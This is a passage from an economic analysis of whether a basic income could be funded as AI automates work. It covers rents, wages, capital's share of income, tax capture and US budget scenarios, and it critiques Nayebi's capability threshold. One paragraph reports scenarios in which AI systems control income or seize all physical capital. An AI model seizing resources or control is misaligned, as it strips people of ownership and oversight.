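Here M is the economy's stock of other resources, S is the amount of them that goes into automated goods, and k measures how much people value land compared with the third good. If M is 100, S is 40 and k is one-half, rent is 30. If the price of automated goods then halves and people buy the same quantity, S falls to 20 and rent rises to 40. If they buy twice as much, S and rent don't change. If they buy three times as much, S rises to 60 and rent falls to 20. Cheaper automated goods therefore raise rent only when people want so few more of them that total spending on them falls.

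The model is not based on data, and it holds M fixed, whereas an automated economy would probably have more of everything except land. Still, it gives a reason to expect the pressure on rents to come late. In the early years of a boom, people with more money may want more goods, travel and computing. Their demand for food and clothing would probably grow less, since few people want to eat three times as much.

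Trammell doubts that ordinary homes will gain much value. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. He expects both to add less value in an automated economy. People who no longer commute could move somewhere cheap and live on their basic income, although many would want to stay near their families and a good hospital. He allows that land might eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

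### How much would landlords take?

No country has a permanent national basic income, so the evidence comes from housing benefits, smaller cash payments and models. Studies of housing benefits disagree widely. Britain reduced the maximum benefit for new claimants in 1996 and 1997 but kept existing claimants on the old rules. *The incidence of UK housing benefit* (Gibbons and Manning, 2006) compared the two groups. Benefits fell by 10 to 15 percent for new claimants relative to existing ones, and the rents they paid fell by 6 to 11 percent. Landlords bore between 60 percent and two-thirds of the cut, which suggests that they had been receiving much of the subsidy. But when a later British reform cut benefits for about a million households, tenants bore about 90 percent of the loss in the short run, according to *The curious incidence of rent subsidies* (2019). Landlords bore more of it where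 the old benefit had looked generous for the tenant's needs.

The most precise estimate comes from Finland, which made its housing allowance more generous for small flats in 2015. *The Incidence of Housing Allowances* (Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, 2022) compares private flats of 15 to 25 square metres with flats of 35 to 45. The monthly allowance rose by about €70 more in the small flats, an increase of 30 percent. For each extra euro of allowance, rents rose by about one cent, and the margin of error rules out much more than six cents.

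This result is encouraging for a basic income, because the allowance worked much like cash. It covered 80 percent of the rent up to a ceiling, and more than four-fifths of recipients already paid rent above the ceiling, so they had to pay any further increase themselves, as they would with a basic income. However, Eerola and colleagues found that hardly anyone moved into a small flat to take advantage of the new rules, possibly because moving is costly and people often stop receiving the allowance before their tenancy ends. A permanent payment would give people more time and more reason to move.

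Comparing small flats with larger ones also cannot detect a rise in all rents. VATT, the institute that published the research, acknowledged in *Housing allowance has less impact on rents than previously believed* that an earlier Finnish study had a similar limit and could not show whether the allowance system itself raises the general level of rents. In the United States, however, *How do changes in housing voucher design affect rent and neighborhood quality* found that when vouchers become more generous across a whole metropolitan area, landlords gain through higher rents and tenants get little improvement in their homes or neighbourhoods. This result may not apply to a basic income, because a voucher holder pays a fraction of household income and the government pays the rest up to a ceiling, so the tenant has little reason to negotiate a rent below that ceiling.

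Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) tried to measure the dividend's effect on prices by comparing Alaska with a weighted blend of similar states. American inflation was changing so sharply around 1982 that no blend matched Alaska well, and the results are compatible with either higher prices or no effect. Trials in poorer countries produced clearer results. Cash worth a quarter of all household spending in Kenyan villages raised prices by only 0.13 percent, because local producers sold more. In the Philippines, the price of eggs rose by 6 to 8 percent in villages where nearly everyone received the money. Landlords in a crowded city cannot increase supply the way sellers in a Kenyan market usually can.

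The closest thing to a test of a citywide basic income is a model of New York. *Universal Basic Income and the City* (Esmkhani, Favilukis and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2021) simulates giving every household $5,000 a year. When local income taxes paid for it, rents fell by 3 percent, because higher taxes led people to work fewer hours, which lowered average income by 1.5 percent and reduced demand for housing. When the money came from outside the city, rents and house prices rose by roughly 1 to 2 percent. Both changes in rent are small, and the fall might not occur in an automated economy, which might produce just as much when people work less. A payment funded by the profits of distant AI companies would more closely resemble the outside money, but it would have to be several times larger than $5,000 to replace wages.

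Widerquist argues in *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?* that the taxes funding a basic income pull housing prices down, because people who pay in more than they receive have less to spend on their own homes and on investment property. He accepts that landlords may still capture part of the payment. Song's model similarly implies that a transfer raises rents only if the recipient spends more of an extra dollar on land than the payer would have. Since poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on housing, the price of cheap flats might well rise while that of expensive ones fell.

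### Permission to build

The extra demand raises rents more where builders can't easily add housing. In the New York model, construction costs rise steeply as a district nears the maximum amount of housing it can hold. Supporters of looser zoning argue that in many cities, permission to build is scarcer than land.

Imagine a plot worth $1 million on which the rules allow two houses. If the city allows 20 flats instead, the plot might double in value, but 20 households now share its cost. For simplicity, each home costs $250,000 to build in both cases:

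| Cost per home | Two houses | Twenty flats |
|---|---|---|
| Land | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Land and building today | $750,000 | $350,000 |
| Land and building if robots halve building costs | $625,000 | $225,000 |

Robots cut the price of a house by 17 percent and the price of a flat by 36 percent. Changing the rules saves more than the robots do and makes the robots more useful. A real city would gain less than this, because flats are smaller than houses and tall buildings cost more per square metre. But a 40 percent rise in housing costs, like the one in the household budget, is much more likely where the rules keep builders out. There, a land tax could recover some of the landlords' gain.

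### Goods valued for rank

Some things are scarce by definition. Only a tenth of pupils can attend the best tenth of schools, even if every school improves. The same is true of the finest view in town and, to some extent, of good lawyers, because a client in a dispute needs a better lawyer than the other side has. If ten families out of a hundred can live beside the best school and everyone's income doubles, the same ten families will probably live there and pay about twice as much for housing.

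People who live on a basic income would lose most of these contests because owners of capital could outbid them. Trammell imagines "quadrillionaires" driving up the price of the world's most beautiful beach while ignoring the million or so family homes around Kansas City. If he is right, competition among the very rich would have little effect on the prices of basic goods. Schools are a harder case because parents with modest incomes also compete for them, partly by bidding for ordinary houses nearby.

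Necessities can also change as other people get richer. A smartphone was once a luxury, but it is now hard to find a flat or deal with a bank without one. A basket of necessities fixed in 1990 would not include one.

### Indexing the payment to prices or to output

A government therefore has to decide whether a basic income should buy a fixed basket or keep up with average income. Suppose real output per head grows 5 percent a year for 30 years, from $90,000 to about $389,000 in today's money. A $15,000 payment that rises only with prices would still buy today's basket, and its cost would fall from 16.7 to 3.9 percent of GDP, but people relying on it would fall steadily further behind everyone else. A payment indexed to GDP per head would reach about $65,000 and still cost 16.7 percent of GDP.

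The case for indexing to prices is that it protects people from poverty at a cost that becomes easier to bear, and leaves more revenue for hospitals and schools if cost disease makes those expensive. The payment would also keep its purchasing power in a recession, whereas one tied to GDP would fall with output, just when more people needed it, unless the government smoothed it over several years.

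But a payment indexed to general prices could fall by more than its recipients' cost of living. In the household budget above, prices in general fell to 86, while the price of the poorest fifth's basket fell only to 94. A $15,000 payment that followed general prices would drop to $12,900, but a basket that used to cost $15,000 would still cost $14,100. To prevent that gap, the government would have to track what recipients buy, and probably their local rents as well.

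The case for indexing a basic income to output rather than prices is stronger when wages have gone. A pensioner whose pension rises only with prices has already shared in growth through a working life, but someone who never has a job would share in it only through the payment. Indexing to output also protects people better when the price of something depends on other people's incomes, as with land and schools. Growiec and colleagues discuss indexing the payment to output or to capital, and expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

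Alaska's dividend depends on the oil fund's average returns over the previous five years, not on either rule, and its value after inflation has declined since 2000. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024) found that the dividend still keeps many children out of poverty but now reduces poverty somewhat less than it used to.

As a compromise, a government could raise the payment each year by inflation plus half the rate of real growth. After the same 30 years, the payment would be about $31,500 and the program would cost 8 percent of GDP. The payment would buy twice as much as it does today and equal a twelfth of GDP per person.

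## What happens to wages, capital income and public budgets

Most people share in economic growth through their wages. If wages stopped keeping up with output, more people would need a basic income, and governments would lose much of the revenue that could pay for one. How likely that is depends mainly on how easily machines can replace workers.

### Why more machines have usually raised wages

Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, use hammers to explain the usual pattern. People only have two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As the number of hammers grows, each one earns its owner less, while the labor of people who can swing them becomes more valuable.

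The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Imagine an economy that produces $100 a year with capital worth $350. Workers receive $60 and owners of capital $40. The amount of capital then quadruples while the number of workers stays the same. Under the standard formula that economists use for this, the outcome is as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wages | Capital income | Capital share |
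|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $100 | $60 | $40 | 40% |
| 0.5 | $143 | $122 | $20 | 14% |
| 1 | $174 | $104 | $70 | 40% |
| 2 | $196 | $84 | $112 | 57% |
| Perfect substitutes | $220 | $60 | $160 | 73% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, wages double, and capital owners earn half as much as before despite having four times as much capital. If it is 2, capital takes a growing share of income, but wages still rise. Extra machines fail to raise wages only when they are perfect substitutes for workers.

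Most evidence puts the elasticity below one. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. But these estimates all come from economies in which machines needed people to run them, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if machines could run without people.

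### When machines can do the whole job

When a machine can do a whole job, pay for that job falls with the machine's price. This has happened to many occupations, and the people who lost their jobs moved to work that machines could not do. If machines could do every task, no such work would be left.

If machines did essentially all work, labour's share of income would fall sharply. Wages could rise or fall, according to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger output. One reason wages might hold up is that people could go on producing things the old way, as long as tools, land and energy cost them no more than before. Wages would fall if the owners of robot factories outbid them for those things.

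In a less extreme case, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that in a competitive economy one labour share maximises wages, and that it depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, further automation raises wages while lowering the share. A fall in the share from 60 to 45 percent, for example, leaves total pay unchanged if output rises by a third.

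That is almost exactly what happens in the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's institute published. By 2030, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, and labour's share drops from 60 to 45 percent. Total pay is therefore about 1 percent lower than without AI, while capital income is about 80 percent higher. Wages in office, sales and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely this scenario is.

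Workers do better in the model when there is time to build more machines. In the long run, investors keep building until the return on capital is back to normal, and the productivity gains go to wages. Until then, machines are scarce and their owners collect more of the gains. In a milder scenario, wages in 2030 are 1.9 percent higher than without AI, but would be 5.5 percent higher if the supply of capital had fully adjusted. Wages can fall for a while if automation saves little. When a machine does a $50 job for $48, the economy gains only $2, but $48 of income moves from workers to the machine's owner.

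### Could capital take nearly all income?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars or redistribution interrupt this. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital raised wages and lowered its own returns, but will probably be right about an automated future. If robots can build and run more robots, each new one earns about as much as the last, and the economy in the last row of the table above keeps accumulating capital. With ten times its original capital, owners would receive 87 percent of all income, and with a hundred times, 99 percent.

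Most people own very little of that capital. By Trammell's figures, the richest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that the capital share could rise a great deal but doubts that it would approach 100 percent. That would require either human work to become worthless or capital to grow without limit. Investors add capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation (the value that machines lose each year) and to reward them for waiting. In the example with an elasticity of 2, quadrupling the capital lowers its return from 11.4 to 8 percent a year. If machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers want another 3 percent, investment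 beyond that point no longer pays, and the capital share stops at 57 percent.

Rapid progress raises this hurdle by making last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht considers depreciation of 30 percent a year plausible for advanced AI hardware, so such machines would have to earn about a third of their value every year. He suggests the capital share might settle at 70 or 80 percent. However, chips become obsolete because newer ones do more for the same money, which also makes the next investment more productive. Albrecht acknowledges that these effects work against each other and does not claim to know which is stronger.

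Whether capital ends up with 80 or 100 percent of income makes little difference to a basic income, since most of the money would have to come from capital either way. Depreciation matters more. In the example, owners receive $112 a year from $1,400 of capital but have to spend $70 of that replacing worn-out machines, which leaves them only $42 to spend, save or pay in tax.

### How labour could keep its share

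Another objection is that a few remaining human tasks could be enough to keep labour's share high. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe an economy that needs many different tasks, none of which can easily replace another. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, their formula becomes

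capital share / labour share = (β / (1 − β))² / k

where k is the amount of capital per worker. Automating more tasks raises β and moves income to capital. But as capital accumulates, k rises, and cost disease moves income back to the tasks that people still do. Here are some results, with output and wages set to 100 at the start:

| Tasks that machines do | Capital per worker | Capital share | Output per worker | Wages |
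|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 20 | 80% | 743 | 221 |
| 90% | 162 | 33% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 19,602 | 33% | 250,000 | 250,000 |

In the second row, automation has advanced faster than investment. Capital takes 80 percent of income, though wages have still more than doubled. In the third row, investment has caught up, and workers again receive two-thirds of output, which is now far larger. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks that machines do approaches 100 percent, but capital's share of income levels off at about a third.

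This is a possibility rather than a forecast. In the same model, the capital share can still approach 100 percent if automation is fast enough compared with investment. The simulation also excludes all technical progress except automation, an assumption that Aghion and colleagues themselves consider too extreme. Reaching the last row of the table would require almost 10,000 times as much capital per worker as in the first row, so a generation of workers could spend their whole careers in conditions like those in the second.

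Jones and Tonetti call the remaining human tasks "weak links". In their model, fitted to past data, these tasks hold growth back so much that it accelerates only slowly, even after machines have taken over most of the work. The disagreement with Trammell and Patel is therefore mostly about whether any weak links will remain. Trammell's argument can hold even if machines don't do every job, as long as every human product has a machine-made alternative that customers find nearly as good, so that they don't spend ever more on the human version as machine-made goods become plentiful. People may always want to watch human athletes, but labour would keep a large share of income only if people spent a large part of their budgets on such things.

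The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, rejects the premise that labour income will collapse in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. Its main evidence is that labour's share of American income mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, because workers who lost their jobs to machines found others. This is good evidence about technologies that left people plenty to do, but much weaker evidence about a technology that can also do the new jobs.

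ITIF also calculated that tax revenue would drop below its starting level of $4.7 trillion if labour's share fell from 57 to 52 percent in a single year, or to about 21 percent after ten years. The calculation leans towards overstating the loss, since it counts no extra tax on the income that moves to capital. But the $4.7 trillion threshold doesn't rise as the economy grows. At growth of about 4 percent a year, which the ITIF figures imply, the economy would be almost 50 percent larger in dollars after ten years. Revenue of $4.7 trillion would then be about a third smaller as a share of GDP, while pensions and public wages would have kept rising.

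### From software to compute and robots

If capital does take most of the income, a government needs to know what kind of capital. Growiec and colleagues separate AI software from the physical capital it needs, which includes robots and compute as well as ordinary machines and buildings. In their model, thinking can come from people or from software, but either needs physical capital to get anything done. They describe three scenarios without government intervention:

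| | Human work | AI software | Physical capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Keeps a stable share | Rises, then fades towards zero | Keeps a stable share |
| AI fully automates some essential tasks | Keeps a stable share in the end | Rises for longer, then fades towards zero | Keeps a stable share |
| AI automates all essential tasks | Falls towards zero | May soar, then fades towards zero | Approaches 100% |

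In the first two scenarios, human work is the scarce input and is paid accordingly. In the third, software can do all the thinking, and it soon becomes plentiful because it can be copied onto any suitable computer. Hardware takes longer to build, so the income goes to whoever owns the hardware. AI companies might therefore earn enormous sums from their models for some years, then lose most of that income to the owners of data centres and robots, though many companies would own both models and hardware. There could also be a period when robots are scarce and physical work pays better than desk work.

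These are long-run tendencies with no timeline, and the model does not include land or energy. If land and energy became scarce, some of the income would go to their owners instead.

Growiec and colleagues add two scenarios in which AI systems control the income themselves, either alongside a human economy that gradually shrinks in comparison or after seizing all physical capital. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, considers this possibility the main weakness in Trammell and Patel's argument, because it is not obvious why people would go on owning machines that outperform them at everything, including investing. But if people kept ownership and controlled a government that could still tax, thezvi thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone in great comfort.

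### Four scenarios for the American budget

Dynan and colleagues studied what happens to public budgets under much milder assumptions. They started from the 30-year projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares official forecasts for Congress. Under current law, the CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later. It also expects total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital, to grow by 1.1 percent a year. Dynan and colleagues then added faster productivity growth from AI in four scenarios:

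| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years, compared with projection | Debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | 136% |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth, through both work and capital | +16% | 126% |
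| 3. Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, labour force participation down 1 point | The richest fifth, through both work and capital | +16% | About 126% |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | 126% |

In the first scenario, debt ends up 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the CBO projects. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue as a share of GDP. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, though higher interest rates offset part of this gain. The remaining 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP.

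Spending lags mainly because of how Congress wrote the rules and how the CBO makes its projections. Social Security ties a new retiree's pension to wages, but after that the pension rises only with prices. When incomes rise, fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. The budgets that Congress sets each year, for areas such as defence, research and transport, would fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056, but they have shown no such trend in recent decades. Dynan and colleagues therefore warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". If Congress kept all this spending in line with GDP, about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

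The second scenario improves the budget more than the first, even though four-fifths of the population gain nothing. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households, so the government collects more when the extra income goes to them. It saves somewhat less on Medicaid, because fewer people start earning too much to qualify, but debt still ends up 49 points lower than projected.

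In the third scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports cost the United States 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The effect on debt is about the same as in the second scenario, but only because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up the lost labour, and because they do not count the extra benefits that people without jobs would claim.

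The fourth scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth as the second and more than twice as much extra GDP, yet debt falls by the same 49 points. The reason is that all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes at a much lower rate. Dynan and colleagues estimate that rate in steps:

1. New investments that earn just enough to be worth making pay about 10 percent.
2. Existing assets and unusually high profits pay about 28 percent. This combines the 21 percent corporate tax with an effective tax of about 9 percent on capital gains, which is low because owners can postpone the tax or avoid it by leaving assets to their heirs.
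3. If half of the income comes from each source, the average rate is 19 percent.
4. Allowing for tax evasion reduces it to 15 percent.

If the richest fifth had received the same gains as a mix of wages and capital income, they would have paid 25.9 percent in tax. Debt would then have been 94 percentage points lower than projected, at about 81 percent of GDP, which is below today's level. The 15 percent rate is a rough estimate, and the result is sensitive to the assumption that half of the income comes from lightly taxed new investment. If more came from unusually high profits, the government would collect more.

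Even this scenario is far from full automation. If workers receive 60 percent of income at first and none of the extra 35 percent, their share falls to about 44 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it falls almost as far by 2030 instead of over three decades. A change that fast would give Congress much less time to rewrite the tax code.

### Why growth doesn't fund a basic income by itself

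In all four scenarios, debt is still higher after 30 years than it is today. Growth reduces government borrowing but doesn't leave a surplus to hand out. The gain of 49 points of GDP is also small compared with the cost of a basic income. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost about 17 percent of GDP at today's output, so the gain would cover about three years of payments. If output per head doubled and the payment rose only with prices, it would cover about six years.

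Calculating the extra tax per person leads to a similar conclusion. If GDP per head were $121,500, 35 percent above today's $90,000, a 15 percent tax on the additional $31,500 would raise about $4,700 a person, and a 25.9 percent tax about $8,200. Neither would pay for a $15,000 basic income, even if none of the money went to pensions, hospitals or interest on the debt. Governments would also have to spend some of it on public services as cost disease made them more expensive.

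Far greater growth would change this. At a tax rate of 15 percent, GDP per head would have to rise by $100,000, to a little over twice its present level, for the extra revenue to cover a payment worth $15,000 in today's money. If output rose tenfold, as some enthusiasts expect, the extra revenue would cover that payment about eight times over. But if the payment rose with GDP and continued to cost about 17 percent of it, no amount of growth would allow a 15 percent tax on the additional income to cover it.

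Existing taxes could also raise less revenue if growth came with falling wages. Dynan and colleagues mostly leave this out, because in their fourth scenario people who keep their jobs earn as much as before. A government that wanted to replace lost wages, and not just prevent poverty, would therefore have to collect a larger share of capital income, through higher taxes or by owning some of the capital.

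## How much capital income a government would have to collect

How large a basic income a government can fund from capital depends on how much of GDP goes to capital and how much of that the government gets. Public capture is the share of capital income or rent that a government actually collects, either through taxes or because it owns some of the capital. The transfer share it can afford is then

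transfer share = public capture × capital share

If capital receives 40 percent of GDP and the government collects 15 percent of that, it can pay out 6 percent of GDP. Other combinations give the following:

| Public capture | Capital share 40% | Capital share 60% | Capital share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| 33% | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about 11 percent of GDP, and paying everyone $15,000 would cost about 17 percent. If the government collected 15 percent of capital income, it could fund the cheaper scheme only once capital income made up nearly three-quarters of all income. If it collected 33 percent, it could fund that scheme today and the more expensive one once capital's share reached half.

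The United States is now near the top left corner of the table. ITIF puts labour's share of income at 57 percent, which leaves 43 percent for capital, and Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would collect about 15 percent of the capital income that AI generates. Moving to the right-hand columns would break sharply with the past. ITIF calculates that labour's share has fallen by about a tenth of a percentage point a year over the last 73 years. At that pace, capital's share would take another 170 years to reach 60 percent.

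European governments collect somewhat more. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* finds that taxes on capital, including property and wealth taxes, took 19.6 percent of capital income across the European Union in 2023. The rate ranged from 7.4 to 27.4 percent among member states, so none reached one-third. Capital income was 48 percent of value added, partly because the calculation counts everything that self-employed people earn as capital income. Multiplying 19.6 percent by 48 percent puts the revenue at 9.4 percent of value added.

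When a tax applies only to what is left after costs, the formula needs one more factor, the share of capital income that remains after those costs. If owners spend a third of their capital income on replacing old machines, a government that takes half of the rest collects only a third of the total.

### Other claims on the revenue

Governments already spend what they collect from capital. As income moved from wages to capital, they would also lose revenue from taxes on wages, and they would have to replace that revenue before they could pay for anything new.

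The European figures show how much this matters. Governments there collect 37 percent of labour income, nearly twice the rate on capital. Suppose capital's share rises from 48 to 80 percent and the rates stay the same:

| Share of value added | Today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 52% | 20% |
| Capital income | 48% | 80% |
| Tax on labour | 19.2% | 7.4% |
| Tax on capital | 9.4% | 15.7% |
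| Total from both taxes | 28.6% | 23.1% |

Revenue from capital rises by two-thirds, but total revenue falls by 5.5 percent of value added. To bring total revenue back to 28.6 percent of value added, governments would have to collect about 27 percent of capital income. To also fund a basic income costing 11 percent of value added, they would have to collect about 40 percent of capital income.

That calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that existing public spending grows as fast as the economy. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. If governments expand services to meet demand, output grows by 12 percent but the deficit widens by 0.87 percent of value added. If they provide the same services as before, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 percent of value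 added. Even that improvement would cover only about a seventh of an 11 percent basic income. Governments would save more if existing cash benefits rose only with prices or wages, or if the basic income replaced some of them.

Iselin and Nunn project in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) that rapid AI growth could raise US federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, or $800 for each of 270 million adults. Iselin said in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) that without substantial changes to how capital is taxed, the government will be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table".

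A country that imports its AI has less capital income to tax. If a third of the capital income earned there goes to foreign owners whom the government cannot reach, collecting 33 percent of the rest yields only 22 percent of the total. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares the United States, where many of the owners live, with Britain and the European Union, which would pay them, and concludes that the two groups need almost opposite policies. In its simulations, a government's solvency depends on whether it taxes enough, not on who owns the capital. Governments that tax enough run surpluses and use them to build up an investment fund. If a government promises a basic income on too narrow a tax base, interest makes its debt grow faster than the economy.

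### Nayebi's capability threshold

The accounting rule doesn't show how good AI has to be. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to calculate this in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), looking at when AI profits could fund a basic income without new taxes, even if no new kinds of jobs appear. Nayebi first posted the paper in May 2025 and has since revised it.

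In the model, machines do a fixed fraction α of all tasks and people do the rest. Output is

Y = A × [(γα)^(1/σ) × K^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is capital, L is labour and A is general productivity. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so ρ = (σ − 1)/σ is negative. AI capability, γ, equals 1 for the automation that existed before AI. A value of 2 is meant to describe machines that are twice as productive at the tasks they do.

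The government collects a share Θ of capital income after a fraction c has gone on operating costs. It can fund a transfer share b when

b = Θ × (1 − c) × capital share

Nayebi assumes that the ratio of capital to GDP settles at a constant level. The capital share then equals S × γ^(1/σ), where S is its value before AI. Solving for γ gives the threshold:

γ* = [b / (Θ × (1 − c) × S)]^σ

The main inputs are American figures:

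| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer share (b) | 11% of GDP | $12,000 a year for each adult |
| Public capture (Θ) | 14.5% | Effective federal corporate tax rate of 13 to 16% |
| Cost share (c) | 60% | OpenAI's gross margin of about 40% |
| Tasks that machines do (α) | 42% | A survey forecast for 2027 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.66 | Midpoint of estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 |
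| Capital divided by yearly GDP | 3.3 | Rates of saving, depreciation and growth |

With these inputs, S is about 14 percent. Dividing 0.11 by 0.145 × 0.40 gives 1.90, dividing that by 0.14 gives about 13.5, and raising the result to the power of 0.66 gives 5.6. AI would therefore have to make machines 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the government collected a third of capital income, the threshold would fall to 3.2.

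Nayebi then estimates when AI might cross this threshold. If capability doubles every year from 2025, it does so in about 2028. The date moves to 2031 if doubling takes two years, 2038 if it takes five, and 2052 if it takes ten. Nayebi bases this range on very different measures of progress, from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which doubles every seven months, to the accuracy of language models, which improves much more slowly. None of them measures how productive machines are across all the tasks they do.

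### Why the threshold does not hold

The capital share of 1.90 calculated above means that capital would have to receive 190 percent of GDP to fund the scheme. Capital cannot receive more than 100 percent, so at a capture of 14.5 percent and a cost share of 60 percent, the government can collect at most 0.145 × 0.40, or 5.8 percent of GDP, however capable AI becomes. That is about half of what the basic income costs.

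Collecting one-third of capital income passes this test, but capital would have to receive 83 percent of all income. The formula's capital share reaches 100 percent when γ is about 3.6, so the model no longer holds at the level of capability that the dates from 2028 to 2052 refer to.

The calculation fails because its parts are inconsistent. The budget formula holds capital at 3.3 times yearly GDP, but when γ is 5.6, the production function requires capital worth more than 11 times yearly GDP. The model's saving rate is far too low to maintain that much capital. The 14 percent starting value is also a third of the capital share that ITIF's figure implies. Correcting the starting value would lower the threshold, but the scheme would still need 190 percent of GDP.

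A cost share of 60 percent is arguably too high, because much of what OpenAI spends on running its models is capital income for the owners of chips and data centres. For the economy as a whole, depreciation is a better measure of cost. In the official figures that Nayebi uses, American private fixed assets depreciated by $3.81 trillion in 2023, which is about 13 percent of GDP, or roughly a third of capital income. With a cost share of one-third, the most that the government could collect rises to 9.7 percent of GDP, which is still too little. With a cost share of 20 percent, which Nayebi mentions as a lower bound, the scheme becomes possible, but only once capital receives 95 percent of all income. The 14.5 percent that the government collects today already pays for other things, so using it for a basic income would mean new taxes or cuts elsewhere.

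Nayebi also finds that the threshold is lower when a few companies dominate AI, because their extra profits add to what the government can tax. With the inputs above, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.4 for a monopoly, 4.9 for three equal firms and 5.6 under perfect competition. But the model applies the AI companies' markup to all of GDP, so three firms would make pure profits worth a third of GDP. Ordinary capital income and pure profits would still have to add up to 190 percent of GDP, which remains impossible.

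Market power may make capital income easier to tax. American taxes fall more heavily on unusually high profits than on ordinary returns. If all the capital income from AI were unusually high profit, the government would collect about 22 percent of it instead of 15, based on the method Dynan and colleagues used. But a monopoly also holds back output, which leaves less to share. Nayebi describes the finding as a result about funding and does not recommend monopoly.

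A more basic problem is that higher capability lowers output in this model. With A, K and L set to 1 and Nayebi's values for the other inputs, output is about 1.96 when γ is 1 and about 0.70 when γ is 2, so doubling the machines' capability shrinks output by almost two-thirds.

This happens because γ multiplies the number of tasks that machines do, not how well they do them. For example, if producing something takes 100 tasks, with machines doing 42 and people doing 58, raising γ to 2 increases the mach tasks to 84. People still have their 58, so the same machines and people must now complete 142 tasks. Nayebi chose this form because if γ multiplied the amount of capital, as in the usual version, its effect on capital's share would shrink towards zero.

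### Better machines or more automation

In the usual version, better machines alone tend to make a basic income harder to fund from capital income, because cost disease moves income to the 58 percent of tasks that people still do. Capital's share of income rises only if machines also take over more tasks.

The next table uses this version with Nayebi's elasticity of 0.66 and keeps the amounts of capital and labour fixed. Output and wages start at 100. The last two columns give the public capture needed to pay each adult $12,000 a year, ignoring operating costs. One column assumes the payment rises with GDP, and the other assumes it rises only with prices.

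| Machine productivity | Tasks that machines do | Output | Wages | Capital share | Capture needed, payment rises with GDP | Capture needed, payment rises with prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 100 | 100 | 38% | 29% | 29% |
| 5.6 | 42% | 163 | 211 | 20% | 55% | 33% |
| 5.6 | 60% | 252 | 230 | 43% | 25% | 10% |
| 5.6 | 80% | 332 | 123 | 77% | 14% | 4% |

In the second row, machines are 5.6 times as productive and output is 63 percent higher, but the owners of capital earn less in total than before. To make the payment rise with GDP, a government would need to collect 55 percent of their income, compared with 29 percent at the start. Workers are doing very well here, so few people would depend on the payment. In the last row, machines are no more productive than in the second but do nearly twice as many tasks, and the share the government would need to collect falls to 14 percent.

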